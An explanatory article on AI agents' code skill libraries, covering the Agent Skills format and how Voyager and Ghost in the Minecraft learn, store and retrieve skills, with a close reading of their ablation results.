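# Code skill libraries in AI agents: how much competence they hold, and whether it can be inspected and corrected

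## What is a code skill library?

A code skill library is a collection of procedures, usually short programs, that an AI agent stores outside its language model and looks up when a later task needs them. When a procedure works, the agent or a person working with the agent adds it to the library without changing the model. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, made the idea well known in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, a single public registry listed a million skills, though most were written instructions rather than pure code. The appeal of these libraries is that a person can open a stored procedure, see what it does and change a line, which can't be done as directly with the numbers inside a neural network.

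### Models, weights and agents

A language model ("the model" for short) is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In an agent, it writes the plans and the code. Its weights are the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, that determine which output follows from which input. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The training program runs the model on some examples, measures the error as a single number, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Then it does the same again, a great many times. With θ for the weights, E for the error and η for a small step size, one step is

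θ′ = θ − η ∇E(θ)

where ∇E(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each weight. A step usually alters a great many weights at once, and a person who looks at the new numbers cannot tell directly from them what the model has learned.

People steer a trained model through the prompt, the text it receives as input. A prompt can hold instructions, a question, documents or worked examples, but it affects the model only while the text is there. An agent is a model in a loop with an environment, such as a web browser, a game or a robot. Software around the model puts a description of the situation into the prompt, the model writes an action or a program, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. The loop runs until the task succeeds or the agent stops trying.

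Nothing in this loop carries over to the next task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge"), give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new. One remedy is to train the model further on its successful runs. The other leaves θ alone and changes an external store L by adding a skill s:

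L′ = L ∪ {s}

On a later task, retrieval (choosing which stored skills to show the model) brings s into the prompt or makes it available to call.

| | Training | Adding to a library |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights, usually many at once | An entry in an external store |
| What drives the change | A measured error and its slope for each weight | A task that succeeded or failed, and a decision about what to keep |
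| What a person finds afterwards | A new set of numbers | A new piece of text or code |
| When the change has an effect | Potentially on every input | Only when retrieval brings up the entry |

Real libraries do more than add new skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on libraries that change over time, lists ten operations, including refining, merging, splitting and pruning skills, and changing the order in which retrieval offers them. Almost no system has all ten, but many have an admission check, a test that a new skill must pass before it enters the library. Li points out that without one, the library is just an unfiltered store that grows. Some systems also combine the two ways of learning by periodically training the content of their library into the weights.

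### What counts as a skill

Broadly, a skill is a stored procedure that an agent can look up and reuse. For example, an agent that has worked out how to download a month's invoices from a supplier's website could store that procedure as a skill. Jiang and colleagues define a skill more precisely by four parts, written as S = (C, π, T, R).

C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no test on the agent's observations and goal. Here it is true if the agent is logged in to that supplier's site and needs invoices. The policy π contains the steps: opening the billing page, setting the dates and pressing export. T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, either because the file has arrived or because the login has expired. R is the interface, which consists of a name, the inputs and the output. For example, it could be a function that takes a month and returns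 a list of files.

Jiang and colleagues justify the four parts by considering what happens when each is removed. Without C, nothing determines when the skill applies. Without T, a program that calls the skill cannot determine when to continue, so skills cannot build on one another. Without R, a procedure may be useful knowledge, but no other program can call it. Without π, only a label remains. In working systems, the parts are often much looser than the notation suggests. For example, C may be a one-sentence description that the model reads, or a similarity score with a cut-off.

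The definition separates skills from plans, which serve a single task, and from episodic memories, which record what happened rather than how to act. Tools are harder to distinguish from skills. Jiang and colleagues define a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search, and a skill may combine several tools. Li instead distinguishes them by history, so the same Python function is a tool if somebody supplies it ready-made and a skill if the agent proposes it, tests it and revises it from experience. Li's version fits the original ambition of an agent that learns. It fits the commercial use of the word less well, because many of the skills now in circulation are curated (written or selected by people) rather than self-written (produced by a model). The two kinds need separate evidence, because a good skill written by an expert is little evidence of whether an agent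 can write its own.

Papers use "skill" for quite different things, and Li distinguishes six senses. One, the capability label, is only a declared role such as "tester", with no procedure behind it. The other five are listed below, each with the form the invoice example would take.

| Kind of skill | The invoice example | Can a person read it? | Can a computer run it? | Can a person edit it without training? |
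|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable code | A function that takes a month and returns files | Yes | Yes | Yes, line by line |
| Written lesson | "Set the dates before pressing export" | Yes | No; it works only through a model that reads it | Yes |
| SKILL.md folder | A page of instructions with an export script beside it | Yes | Only the code inside it, if there is any | Yes |
| Trained add-on to the weights | Extra weights from training on successful downloads | No | Only together with a compatible model | No |
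| Record of a past run | A log of the clicks and results from one download | Yes | No | In part |

How a skill can be checked also depends on its form. A unit test, which is a small program, can check a function by running it on known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A written lesson has no such test. The only evidence that it is right is better performance on later tasks, which may have other causes. Trained add-ons are small sets of extra weights adjusted by training while the rest of the network stays fixed, and their contents can be seen only through the agent's behaviour. They are more like training than like a library, and they lack the readability that makes libraries interesting. Records of past runs are on the border between skills and memory, and Li counts one as a skill only if the agent can invoke it.

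Li's marks in the column on reading classify designs, and a "yes" means that the skill exists as text a person could audit. It does not measure whether someone who reads the text can predict what the agent will do. Readers may be able to predict this fairly well from code, at least while it runs as written, but a lesson is a less reliable guide because the model has to interpret the words first.

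### From options to Voyager

The idea of a stored procedure is much older than language models. Jiang and colleagues trace it to cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, computer models of human thinking that had a separate memory for how to do things. A more direct precursor comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described "options", reusable sub-policies that let a learner treat a long series of actions, such as walking to the door, as one choice. An option has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a policy that selects the actions, and a condition for stopping. These correspond to C, π and T. Jiang and colleagues add the interface R because a higher-level policy selects options implicitly, whereas other programs must be able to call a skill by name.

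Options were generally stored as tables of numbers or in neural networks, so they could be reused but not read. Research on program learning produced skills that people could read. DreamCoder, presented by Kevin Ellis and colleagues in 2021, solved puzzles by writing small programs and turned recurring fragments into new functions in its library. It had to search for those programs within a small special-purpose language. Language models removed much of that limit because they could write ordinary code from a request in English. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google used such a model to control robots. The model wrote Python programs that called primitives, which are basic actions written by human programmers, such as moving the gripper to a position.

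Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, followed in May 2023. It combined model-written code with a store that grew as the agent played, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Ghost in the Minecraft, from the same month, stored successful plans instead of programs. Research grew slowly at first. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, two date from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Li does not claim that the count is exhaustive, and the selection rules probably exaggerate the gap in 2024, but the jump in 2026 is too large for selection alone to explain.

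### The Agent Skills format

Part of that jump came after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a commercial product called Agent Skills in October 2025. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December. The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by instructions in plain text. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional, so a folder with no code is a valid skill.

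Skills load in stages so that a large collection does not fill the prompt. When the agent starts, the software loads only the names and descriptions, which take up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens, and opens further files only as it needs them. The model itself therefore chooses which skills to retrieve, based on a list of short descriptions. With 200 skills, the names and descriptions would still take up around 20,000 tokens before the agent began to work.

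Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill for Claude, which could already understand PDF documents but had little ability to fill in forms. The skill has a main file, a second file of instructions that the agent reads only when filling in forms, and a Python script that extracts every form field from a document. The agent can run the script without reading the script or the PDF into its prompt, and the script does the same thing each time. The skill therefore holds some of its competence in code and some in prose that the model has to interpret.

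Anthropic compares such a skill to an onboarding guide for a new employee, so the human author is the teacher, unlike in Voyager. The company also suggests asking Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and hopes agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

Other companies adopted the format quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on 19 December that OpenAI was not on the list of adopters, then added a day later that the documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now covered skills. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, had integrated the format by 22 October 2026. That day, Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI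 and the payments company Block. Versioned releases and security guidance for people who write and install skills were still on a proposed roadmap.

Anthropic also gives totals of one million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. These figures match the counts from skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. According to Vercel's own report, which the API directory APIs.io summarises in *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), the registry took seven months to reach a million skills, while GitHub took 27 months to reach a million code repositories. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth of skills, because a skill can be a single page of text. The 375 most popular skills, 0.04% of the registry, account for 62% of installations, and nearly half of all skills have been installed exactly once. Installation counts also don't measure whether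 a skill was used or whether it worked.

Public registries leave out companies' internal libraries. In *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement of the handover, Angie Jones describes an internal marketplace at Block with hundreds of skills for work such as incident response and code review. At BetterFutureLabs, engineers update the shared code-review skill whenever a review turns up a recurring problem that the skill missed, and everyone who uses it gets the new version. In this simple form of learning without training, people learn from the missed problems and pass the lessons to the agents through the library.

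### What is at stake

When an agent succeeds by running a stored program, its library may still have contributed little. The model might have been able to write the program afresh, or the primitives that the program calls might do most of the task. Researchers usually measure the library's contribution with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse the system performs.

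A person can read and edit a code skill library, but doing so may not correct the agent. Anthropic advises users to read the files of any skill from a less trusted source before installing it, which assumes that reading reveals what matters. However, the model decides whether to use a skill and how to adapt it, and its weights also hold procedures that appear in no file. Fixing a faulty entry may therefore correct the agent's behavior, or the agent may keep making the same mistake without using the entry.

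A new library entry is quick to write and easy to delete, but it helps only if the agent retrieves it at the right moment. Training the model's weights can change behaviour across many situations at once, including some that nobody meant to change. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same amount of compute, because an agent that builds a library also gets more attempts at its tasks, and extra attempts can raise its score even if it never uses what it stored.

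## How do Voyager and Ghost in the Minecraft learn and recall a skill?

Minecraft is a video game with no fixed goal, where players dig up blocks and make them into tools and other items. The tools form a sequence, because players need at least a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron ore, and an iron one to mine diamond. Voyager and Ghost in the Minecraft both use OpenAI's language models to play the game.

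### Voyager's loop

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that begins when GPT-4 proposes a task. The prompt gives the overall aim, to discover as many different things as possible, and describes the agent's inventory, health, position and surroundings. It also lists the tasks the agent has completed and failed. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, supplies background by writing questions about the situation and answering them. GPT-4 replies with its reasoning and one short instruction, such as to mine three logs.

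The prompt also instructs GPT-4 to avoid tasks that can only be checked by sight, such as placing blocks, building and trading, because the version Voyager used accepted only text and the system could not see the screen. This limits which skills the library can hold. In a separate demonstration, where people watched the screen and gave feedback, Voyager built a house and a portal to another part of the game.

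Next, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. Mineflayer, an existing programming interface for controlling a Minecraft character, has functions for actions such as walking to a position or equipping an item, so GPT-4 doesn't have to start from key presses. Wang and colleagues added their own primitives on top of it, including mineBlock, craftItem, smeltItem and killMob. A single call to craftItem finds a nearby crafting table, walks the character to it, looks up the recipe and makes the item. GPT-4's prompt includes these primitives and any skills retrieved from the library.

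The prompt specifies functions that later functions can build on. Each should have a meaningful name, check whether the agent has the items it needs, and collect whatever is missing. However, a function may take only one argument, the game character. Quantities are therefore fixed in the code, and the library contains functions such as smeltFiveRawIron, catchFiveFishSafely and mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0. A more general smelting function would take the material and the quantity as inputs. Under Jiang and colleagues' four-part definition, the interface R of these skills is little more than a name.

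The function then runs in the game and produces two kinds of text feedback. Game messages report on progress, for example that the agent cannot make an iron chestplate because it needs seven more iron ingots. Wang and colleagues put many such messages into the primitives, so the feedback often explains why a step failed. The other kind is error traces from the JavaScript interpreter. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. The interpreter reported that no item had that name and gave the line number, and GPT-4 changed the program to craft a wooden axe. If the character dies during a run, it comes back to life with its inventory intact.

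GPT-4, prompted separately as a judge, then decides whether the agent has completed the task. The judge receives the task, some background and the agent's state after the run. It returns a yes or no with its reasoning, and advice if the answer is no. It is not given the program or a record of the run, so for many tasks the verdict depends on the final inventory. One worked example in the judge's prompt treats rotten flesh as proof that the agent has killed a zombie, though flesh from an earlier fight would look the same. The judge also has to deal with impossible tasks, because GPT-4 sometimes proposes items that are not in the game. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends the system with images, gives the example of a copper sword.

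If the judge answers yes, the program enters the library and GPT-4 proposes another task. If the judge answers no, GPT-4 receives its last program, the game messages, any error trace and the judge's advice. It must explain what went wrong and write a plan before it writes new code. After four failed rounds, the software adds the task to the list of failures and the agent moves on to another task. GPT-4 can propose the failed task again later, when the agent may have better tools or more skills.

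### The stone shovel, from draft to skill

To make a stone shovel, the player turns logs into planks and planks into sticks, then combines two sticks with one cobblestone at a crafting table, according to MGN's player guide *Minecraft Stone shovel*.

Wang and colleagues use this task to illustrate game messages. An early draft of the program tried to make the sticks when the agent had no planks. The game returned two messages: the agent could not make sticks because it needed two more planks, and it could not make the shovel because it needed two more sticks. The missing planks had caused both failures. GPT-4 revised the program to check for planks before making sticks. In plain words, the new version works like this:

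```
if there is too little cobblestone, mine some
if there are fewer than 2 sticks:
    if there are fewer than 2 acacia planks:
        mine 1 acacia log
        craft acacia planks
    craft sticks
craft the stone shovel
```

One log is enough because it makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. When the new version runs, the shovel should appear in the inventory, where the judge can detect it. Wang and colleagues give craftStoneShovel as an example of a program added to the library this way, and the agent obtained a stone shovel in all three of their main runs.

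The program is limited to the wood available where GPT-4 wrote it. It counts only acacia planks and mines only acacia logs, although any kind of wood would work. In an oak forest, an agent without planks or sticks would find nothing to mine at that step. GPT-4 could fix this when it is given the program again, but any function that calls the stored version unchanged inherits the restriction.

### Storing and finding programs

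Once the judge has approved a program, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it in at most six sentences. For the shovel, this might be that the function makes a stone shovel from cobblestone and sticks, after collecting any materials that are missing. Another model turns the description d into an embedding e(d), a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The embedding is the key under which the library stores the program p:

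e(d) → p

When Voyager gets a new task, GPT-3.5 first writes general advice on how to carry it out. Voyager computes an embedding of this advice together with the latest game feedback. It then finds the five skills whose description embeddings are closest and puts their code, without the descriptions, into GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 can call the stored functions, copy parts of them or ignore them.

*VOYAGER* (Xie, 2023), a set of lecture slides by one of the system's developers, gives the example of crafting an iron pickaxe. GPT-3.5's advice is that this takes three iron ingots and two sticks. Voyager then retrieves five skills: smelting iron ingots, crafting sticks, making a crafting table, making a furnace and crafting a wooden pickaxe. The task's name mentions neither ingots nor sticks, so Voyager relies on the advice to find the skills for making them.

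In a test with 309 samples, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time. Showing GPT-4 five programs instead of one therefore makes up for most ranking errors. The test measured only whether the right skill reached the prompt, so GPT-4 could still fail to use it well.

Retrieval runs again before every draft because the feedback changes. For example, after the message about missing planks, the query for the stone shovel contains the word "planks", which should rank skills for making planks higher. This matters for long tasks, where GPT-3.5's initial advice may leave out a step that only a failed run reveals.

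Voyager's skill library is an ordinary folder on disk. According to *Voyager*, an entry on the source code in the Commonplace knowledge base, the programs and descriptions are stored in separate locations, alongside an index and a database of embeddings. If GPT-4 writes a function whose name is already in the library, Voyager uses the new version instead of the old one and gives it a version number. Voyager has no other way of retiring a skill. MineDojo, the GitHub organisation that publishes Voyager's code, provides libraries from earlier runs, and a user can start the agent in a new world with one of them by giving it the folder's location.

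### Skills that call other skills

Because the skills are functions, one can call another by name. Wang and colleagues print the second version of smeltFiveRawIron, which starts by checking whether the agent has a furnace. If not, it calls craftFurnace, which is not one of the primitives. It then looks for an empty space next to the agent, places the furnace there and smelts five pieces of iron with coal. Similarly, catchFiveFishSafely calls craftFishingRod if the agent has no rod.

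These calls save GPT-4 from working out the earlier steps again. To write the smelting program, it needs only the name of craftFurnace and a description of what that function does. A later program for iron tools could call the smelting function in the same way, so a few lines of code can set off a long series of actions. Any mistake in craftFurnace also affects every program that calls it.

The smelting function checks for the furnace but not for the iron or the coal, although the prompt requires GPT-4 to check for all the items a function needs. If the agent runs it without coal, the smelting step fails. Such an omission can stay hidden while the agent is learning, because GPT-4 tends to write the function when the materials are already in the inventory.

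### One success is enough

Voyager adds a program to its skill library after one successful run. It doesn't test the program again in another place, with a different inventory or after the agent has lost its tools, so parts of a stored function may never have run.

The program craftWoodenPlanks, for example, has a fault in one branch. The program searches the inventory for any of seven kinds of log, so that it can make planks of the same kind. If it finds none, it calls mineWoodLog to get one but doesn't search the inventory again afterwards. The kind of wood is still unset, so the program would fail when it tried to craft planks of an undefined type. The agent presumably had a log already when the judge approved the program. The fault would also be easy to miss in later use, because the failed run leaves a log in the inventory and the next attempt works.

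The judge makes mistakes too. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes did not accept spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Such a mistake wastes attempts and can keep a good program out of the library. If the judge approves a program that has not done its job, the program stays in the library and Voyager can retrieve it for later tasks. Even so, Voyager found 73% fewer kinds of item without the judge.

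Newer systems have the same difficulty. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes an agent that writes skills and tests them with its own checks. These checks disagreed with the real tests on 33 tasks. In 25 of these, the agent's check passed work that the real test failed, and in the other eight it failed correct work. In five of those eight, the software meant to write or run the check had broken down. Many of the wrong passes involved output that was largely right but failed on a few unusual cases, as the program for planks does.

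*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents checked their own work in more than 99% of cases. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time on average, but many wrong results went unreported. For agents like these, a passed check is weaker evidence than a failed one, which is a problem for a library that adds skills because they passed. The rates probably don't apply to Voyager, because many of its tasks only require obtaining an item, and the agent's inventory is enough to verify most of those.

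### Ghost in the Minecraft starts from the goal

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a goal instead of letting the model choose one. Every goal specifies an item, a quantity, the materials and tool required, and a few sentences of useful information. The researchers wanted the agent to be able to obtain all 262 items on their list for the Overworld, the part of the game where players begin.

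GPT-3.5 fills in this form using a knowledge base of crafting recipes and text from a Minecraft wiki. The software uses an embedding of the goal to find relevant passages. For a wooden pickaxe, the recipe lists three planks, two sticks and a crafting table. The knowledge base also includes the fact that diamonds are often between levels 10 and 12 underground. The prompt tells GPT-3.5 to rely on these texts and not only on what it already knows, so Ghost in the Minecraft starts with a good deal of knowledge that Voyager has to get from its model or by trying things out.

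Ghost in the Minecraft divides goals recursively. Each material or tool on a goal's form becomes a goal with its own form, and this continues until the remaining items require nothing. For a stone shovel, the first level would contain cobblestone, sticks and a crafting table. Cobblestone requires a wooden pickaxe, sticks require planks, and planks require logs, which the agent can collect by hand. The result is a tree with the shovel at the top, and the agent completes everything below an item before starting on that item. Voyager discovered the missing planks only when a program failed, whereas Ghost in the Minecraft includes them in the tree before the agent acts.

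### Nine actions written by hand

For each of these smaller goals, GPT-3.5 writes a list of actions drawn from a small set: equip, explore, approach, mine or attack, dig down, go up, build, craft or smelt, and apply, which means using a tool on something. Zhu and colleagues chose this set by having GPT-3.5 break 3,141 ready-made Minecraft tasks into steps, then keeping the frequent actions and merging similar ones. The researchers themselves wrote the scripts that carry out the actions.

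These scripts carry out much of the gameplay. The explore script divides the world into squares 20 blocks wide and searches them in order. Underground, it digs its own tunnel, and it stops after 10,000 steps. The approach script uses A*, a standard pathfinding method, and can jump or place blocks to climb. The attack script follows a creature until it dies, then picks up whatever it drops. Zhu and colleagues also set the character's strength and block-breaking speed to 100, largely following an earlier Minecraft project.

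GPT-3.5 writes the list as structured text, with a name, arguments and an expected result for each action. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives "equip(sword)" as an example of this structured text and contrasts it with writing code. The agent carries out the actions in order and stops if one fails. GPT-3.5 then receives the reason for the failure and the current inventory, explains what went wrong, and plans again from that point. This resembles Voyager's rounds of revision, but GPT-3.5 can only rearrange the actions it has or change their arguments. Its prompt includes the instruction "You cannot define any new function."

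### A memory of plans

The memory is a dictionary that maps each goal to the lists of actions that have achieved it. When the agent reaches a goal, the software adds the list of the agent's actions to the end of that goal's entry. The first time a goal comes up, GPT-3.5 plans without an example. After that, the prompt includes the first list stored for the goal as a reference plan.

Once an entry contains five lists, GPT-3.5 replaces them with one general plan. Its instructions are to include every necessary step, even if some runs succeeded without it by luck, and to leave out steps that served only an unusual situation. If the agent found iron ore on the surface in one run but had to dig for it in the other four, the plan should include digging. The plan for iron ore might be to dig down to level 53 with a stone pickaxe, explore until the agent finds the ore, approach it and mine it.

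To fill the memory efficiently, Zhu and colleagues had the agent practise each small goal separately, starting with the required materials and tools, until it had succeeded five times. A plan for the stone shovel learned this way could consist of a single craft action, because other plans would cover getting the sticks and cobblestone.

Ghost in the Minecraft stores readable plans, not programs that the agent wrote. The plans have no conditions or loops, and one plan cannot call another. Instead, the tree of goals that GPT-3.5 builds from the recipes links making sticks to making a shovel. If a plan doesn't fit the situation, GPT-3.5 has to adapt it when writing the new list of actions. Because Ghost in the Minecraft keeps its plans for later use, they fall somewhere between plans and skills in Jiang and colleagues' terms.

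Every goal is a quantity of some item, so the inventory shows whether a plan has succeeded and can enter the memory, and a judge like Voyager's would add little. The combined plans go through no comparable check. Zhu and colleagues describe no trial run of GPT-3.5's summary before it is placed at the head of the entry. The summary draws on five successes, where a Voyager skill may have only one, but the agent may never have carried out that exact list of actions. If GPT-3.5 leaves out a necessary step, the plan remains the reference until there are enough new successes for another summary.

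### What each system keeps

| | Voyager | Ghost in the Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | JavaScript functions written by GPT-4 | Lists of actions that reached a goal, and GPT-3.5's summaries of them |
| Who wrote the layer beneath | The researchers wrote the primitives, using the existing Mineflayer interface | The researchers wrote the scripts for the nine actions |
| Admission check | One run that a second GPT-4 judges successful | One run that obtains the item; no separate check for summaries |
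| How it finds a stored item | It compares embeddings and takes the five closest | It looks up the goal in a dictionary |
| How stored items combine | One function calls another | The tree of goals determines the order |

Both systems depend on code that people wrote, but they divide the work between that code and the model differently. For example, to fill a bucket with water in Voyager, GPT-4 wrote a function that searches for water, walks the character up to it, turns to face it, equips the bucket and uses it. The stored skill shows each of these steps, which GPT-4 had to put in the right order. In Ghost in the Minecraft, the same job is a single action, `apply`, with the water and the bucket as its arguments. The stored plan records that the agent fills the bucket, but the steps for doing so are in the researchers' script.

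## How much of the Minecraft results depends on the stored skills?

Voyager and Ghost in the Minecraft both do better with their stored skills than without them. The gain is small or absent on easy tasks and larger on long ones. In both systems, the stored skills are only one of several sources of ability.

### Four places where ability can sit

Getting a piece of rotten flesh is one of the simpler tasks in Minecraft. A player usually does it by killing a zombie, which means knowing that zombies drop the flesh, finding one, winning the fight and picking up the flesh. An agent can get these abilities from different sources.

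An agent's knowledge of Minecraft can come from the model's weights. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how agents discover tools, splits the chance of getting rotten flesh from a zombie into the chances of seeing a zombie, then recognising that it drops rotten flesh, and then killing it. The second part is trivial for Voyager because GPT-4 had already learned the basics of Minecraft in training, whereas a person new to the game would have to find out what zombies drop.

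Fighting is built into the primitives. With one line of code, a program can call killMob, which makes the character attack a creature and collect what it drops.

A third source is the prompt, including any outside knowledge and feedback the software adds to it. The prompt for Voyager's judge contains the rotten flesh example itself. Wang and colleagues also let GPT-3.5 consult a Minecraft wiki when it answers questions, but they treat this as optional because GPT-3.5 already understands the game well. Wiki text and recipes are central to Ghost in the Minecraft.

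The skill library is the fourth place where Voyager's competence is held. With the stored program combatZombieWithSword, for example, GPT-4 doesn't have to work out again how to arm the character for a zombie fight. However, such a program depends on lower-level primitives, and GPT-4 could probably write it again if it were lost.

### What an ablation measures

With P for performance, an ablation of the library measures

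Δ = P(model, primitives, prompts, library) − P(model, primitives, prompts)

The drop in Voyager's performance when its library is removed shows how much worse the agent does with everything else in place, not the library's share of the agent's ability. Changing other parts of the agent also caused large losses. In the exploration test, the agent had 160 rounds of prompting to find as many kinds of item as possible. It found 93% fewer when tasks were chosen at random instead of proposed by GPT-4, and 73% fewer without the judge. It found 5.7 times as many when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, so switching to GPT-3.5 means a loss of about 82%. These three losses add up to 248%, so they can't be shares of the agent's ability.

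The losses from removing each part add up to more than 100% because the parts depend on each other. A program needs a model to write it and primitives to call, so removing either could make the agent fail completely, and each would then seem to account for all of its performance. The reverse happens when one part can replace another. If GPT-4 can rewrite a missing program in a round or two, removing the library lowers performance only slightly. A small loss therefore means that the agent can manage without its library, but it may still have relied heavily on the stored programs when it had them.

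Removing one part can also change how the others work. Without the judge, Voyager uses four rounds on every task, even if the first program worked, so it gets through at most 40 tasks in 160 rounds. It also no longer checks that a program works before adding it to the library. The 73% drop therefore reflects wasted rounds and possibly a worse library, as well as the loss of the judge's verdicts.

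The random tasks came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so the agent could get a task long before it had the tools for it. Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed sequence of ten tasks, from mining logs to mining a diamond. This also did worse than letting GPT-4 propose the tasks, though ten tasks were unlikely to yield many kinds of item.

The GPT-3.5 result is easier to interpret because only the code writing changed. GPT-4 still proposed the tasks and judged the results. The loss of about 82% is therefore good evidence that much of Voyager's ability depends on how well the model writes code.

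### Voyager with and without its library

Without the library, GPT-4 gets no stored programs when it writes code, but it still has the primitives, the feedback, the judge and its own last draft. Wang and colleagues compared how well the versions with and without the library could reach each level of tools within 160 rounds and complete four unseen tasks in a new world within 50.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
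|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 rounds (3 of 3 runs) | 7 rounds (3 of 3) |
| Stone tool | 11 rounds (3 of 3) | 9 rounds (3 of 3) |
| Iron tool | 21 rounds (3 of 3) | 29 rounds (3 of 3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 rounds (1 of 3) | None (0 of 3) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 rounds (3 of 3) | 36 rounds (2 of 3) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 rounds (3 of 3) | 30 rounds (3 of 3) |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 rounds (3 of 3) | 27 rounds (3 of 3) |
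| New world: compass | 18 rounds (3 of 3) | 26 rounds (3 of 3) |

The library makes no clear difference to wooden and stone tools, as one would expect when the agent has stored only a few programs. The agent reached iron tools eight rounds sooner on average with the library, but the runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 7 rounds with it and 11 without. The diamond result is weaker evidence still, because only one of the six runs succeeded, and there was a 50% chance that it would be one of the three with the library even if the library made no difference.

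In the exploration test, the version without a library tended to level off in later stages. This fits the tool results, because later items take more steps and can build on more stored programs.

The tasks in the new world are a better test, because the agent starts with a full library and an empty inventory. Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs with the library, taking about 19 rounds on average, and in 11 of 12 without it, taking about 30. GPT-4 could therefore do nearly all of this work without stored skills, and the library mainly reduced the number of rounds, by over a third. The reduction appears in all four tasks and is clearest for the compass, where the runs varied by only two or three rounds.

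These tasks were new but fairly close to what the agent had done before. According to Wang and colleagues' lists of items, none of the three exploration runs had produced a diamond pickaxe, golden sword, lava bucket or compass. But one run had produced gold ingots, a diamond sword and a clock, and the other two had each filled a bucket with water. The stored programs probably covered many of the steps in the new tasks, though not the last one.

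Wang and colleagues also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into smaller ones and works through them. AutoGPT failed all 12 runs without the library and solved four with it (one diamond pickaxe, one golden sword and two compasses). *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, concludes from this result that a library can remain useful after the agent that built it is gone. That seems right, since the programs worked for an agent that hadn't written them.

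But AutoGPT with Voyager's library managed four of 12, far fewer than the 11 that Voyager managed without the library. AutoGPT has no judge, so it treats a smaller goal as complete if the code runs without an error, even if the item never reaches the inventory. On these tasks, Voyager's loop of checking and feedback achieved much more on its own than the library did in AutoGPT.

This evidence has three main weaknesses. First, Wang and colleagues ran each version only three times, which is too few to detect anything but large effects.

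The experiments also counted rounds rather than total compute. A round with the library has up to five extra programs in the prompt, and the count leaves out the rounds the agent spent building the library. If the library came from one 160-round run and saves 11 rounds per task, it takes about 15 new tasks to make up for those rounds. A comparison with equal compute would show whether an agent without a library could do better with the same amount.

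The third weakness is that Wang and colleagues never tested Voyager without the primitives, although robotics researchers have run this kind of test on their own systems. Their comparison with ReAct, a simpler method in which GPT-4 also wrote code for the game, does show that a capable model and an interface to the game are not enough. ReAct's three exploration runs each found two to four kinds of item, such as dirt and sand. But ReAct was told only to explore and get as many items as possible, and it had nothing to suggest the next task. It is unknown how far Voyager would get if it had to write its own mining and fighting code.

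### Memory in Ghost in the Minecraft

Zhu and colleagues ran a larger ablation, with 40 games per setting. The agent had to get a diamond from scratch within 10 minutes of game time. They started with GPT-3.5 and the hand-written actions, then added one part at a time.

| Parts in use | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and the actions | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| With the tree of goals | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
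| With feedback as well | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| With outside knowledge as well | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| With the memory of plans as well | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

The memory of plans raised the number of games that ended with a diamond from 14 to 27 out of 40, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The wiki text and recipes had already raised it from 2 to 14, partly by giving the model the levels where diamonds are common. For the stone pickaxe, results without the memory left no room for improvement.

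The memory raised the diamond rate mostly by helping the agent get an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine diamond. Among games in which the agent got an iron pickaxe, 61% went on to a diamond without the memory and 71% with it. If that rate had stayed at 61%, the extra iron pickaxes alone would have raised the share of all games that reached a diamond from 35% to about 58%, so around 70% of the gain comes from earlier steps in the chain. Similarly, the library in Voyager matters more when a task has many steps.

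The order in which Zhu and colleagues added the parts also affects how much of the improvement is credited to each one. A stored plan that tells the agent to dig to a particular level contains the same fact as the wiki passage about that level. If they had added the memory first, some of the improvement credited to the outside knowledge might have been credited to the memory instead. They did not test the memory without the wiki text, so the 32.5 points are what the memory adds to a system that already has everything else.

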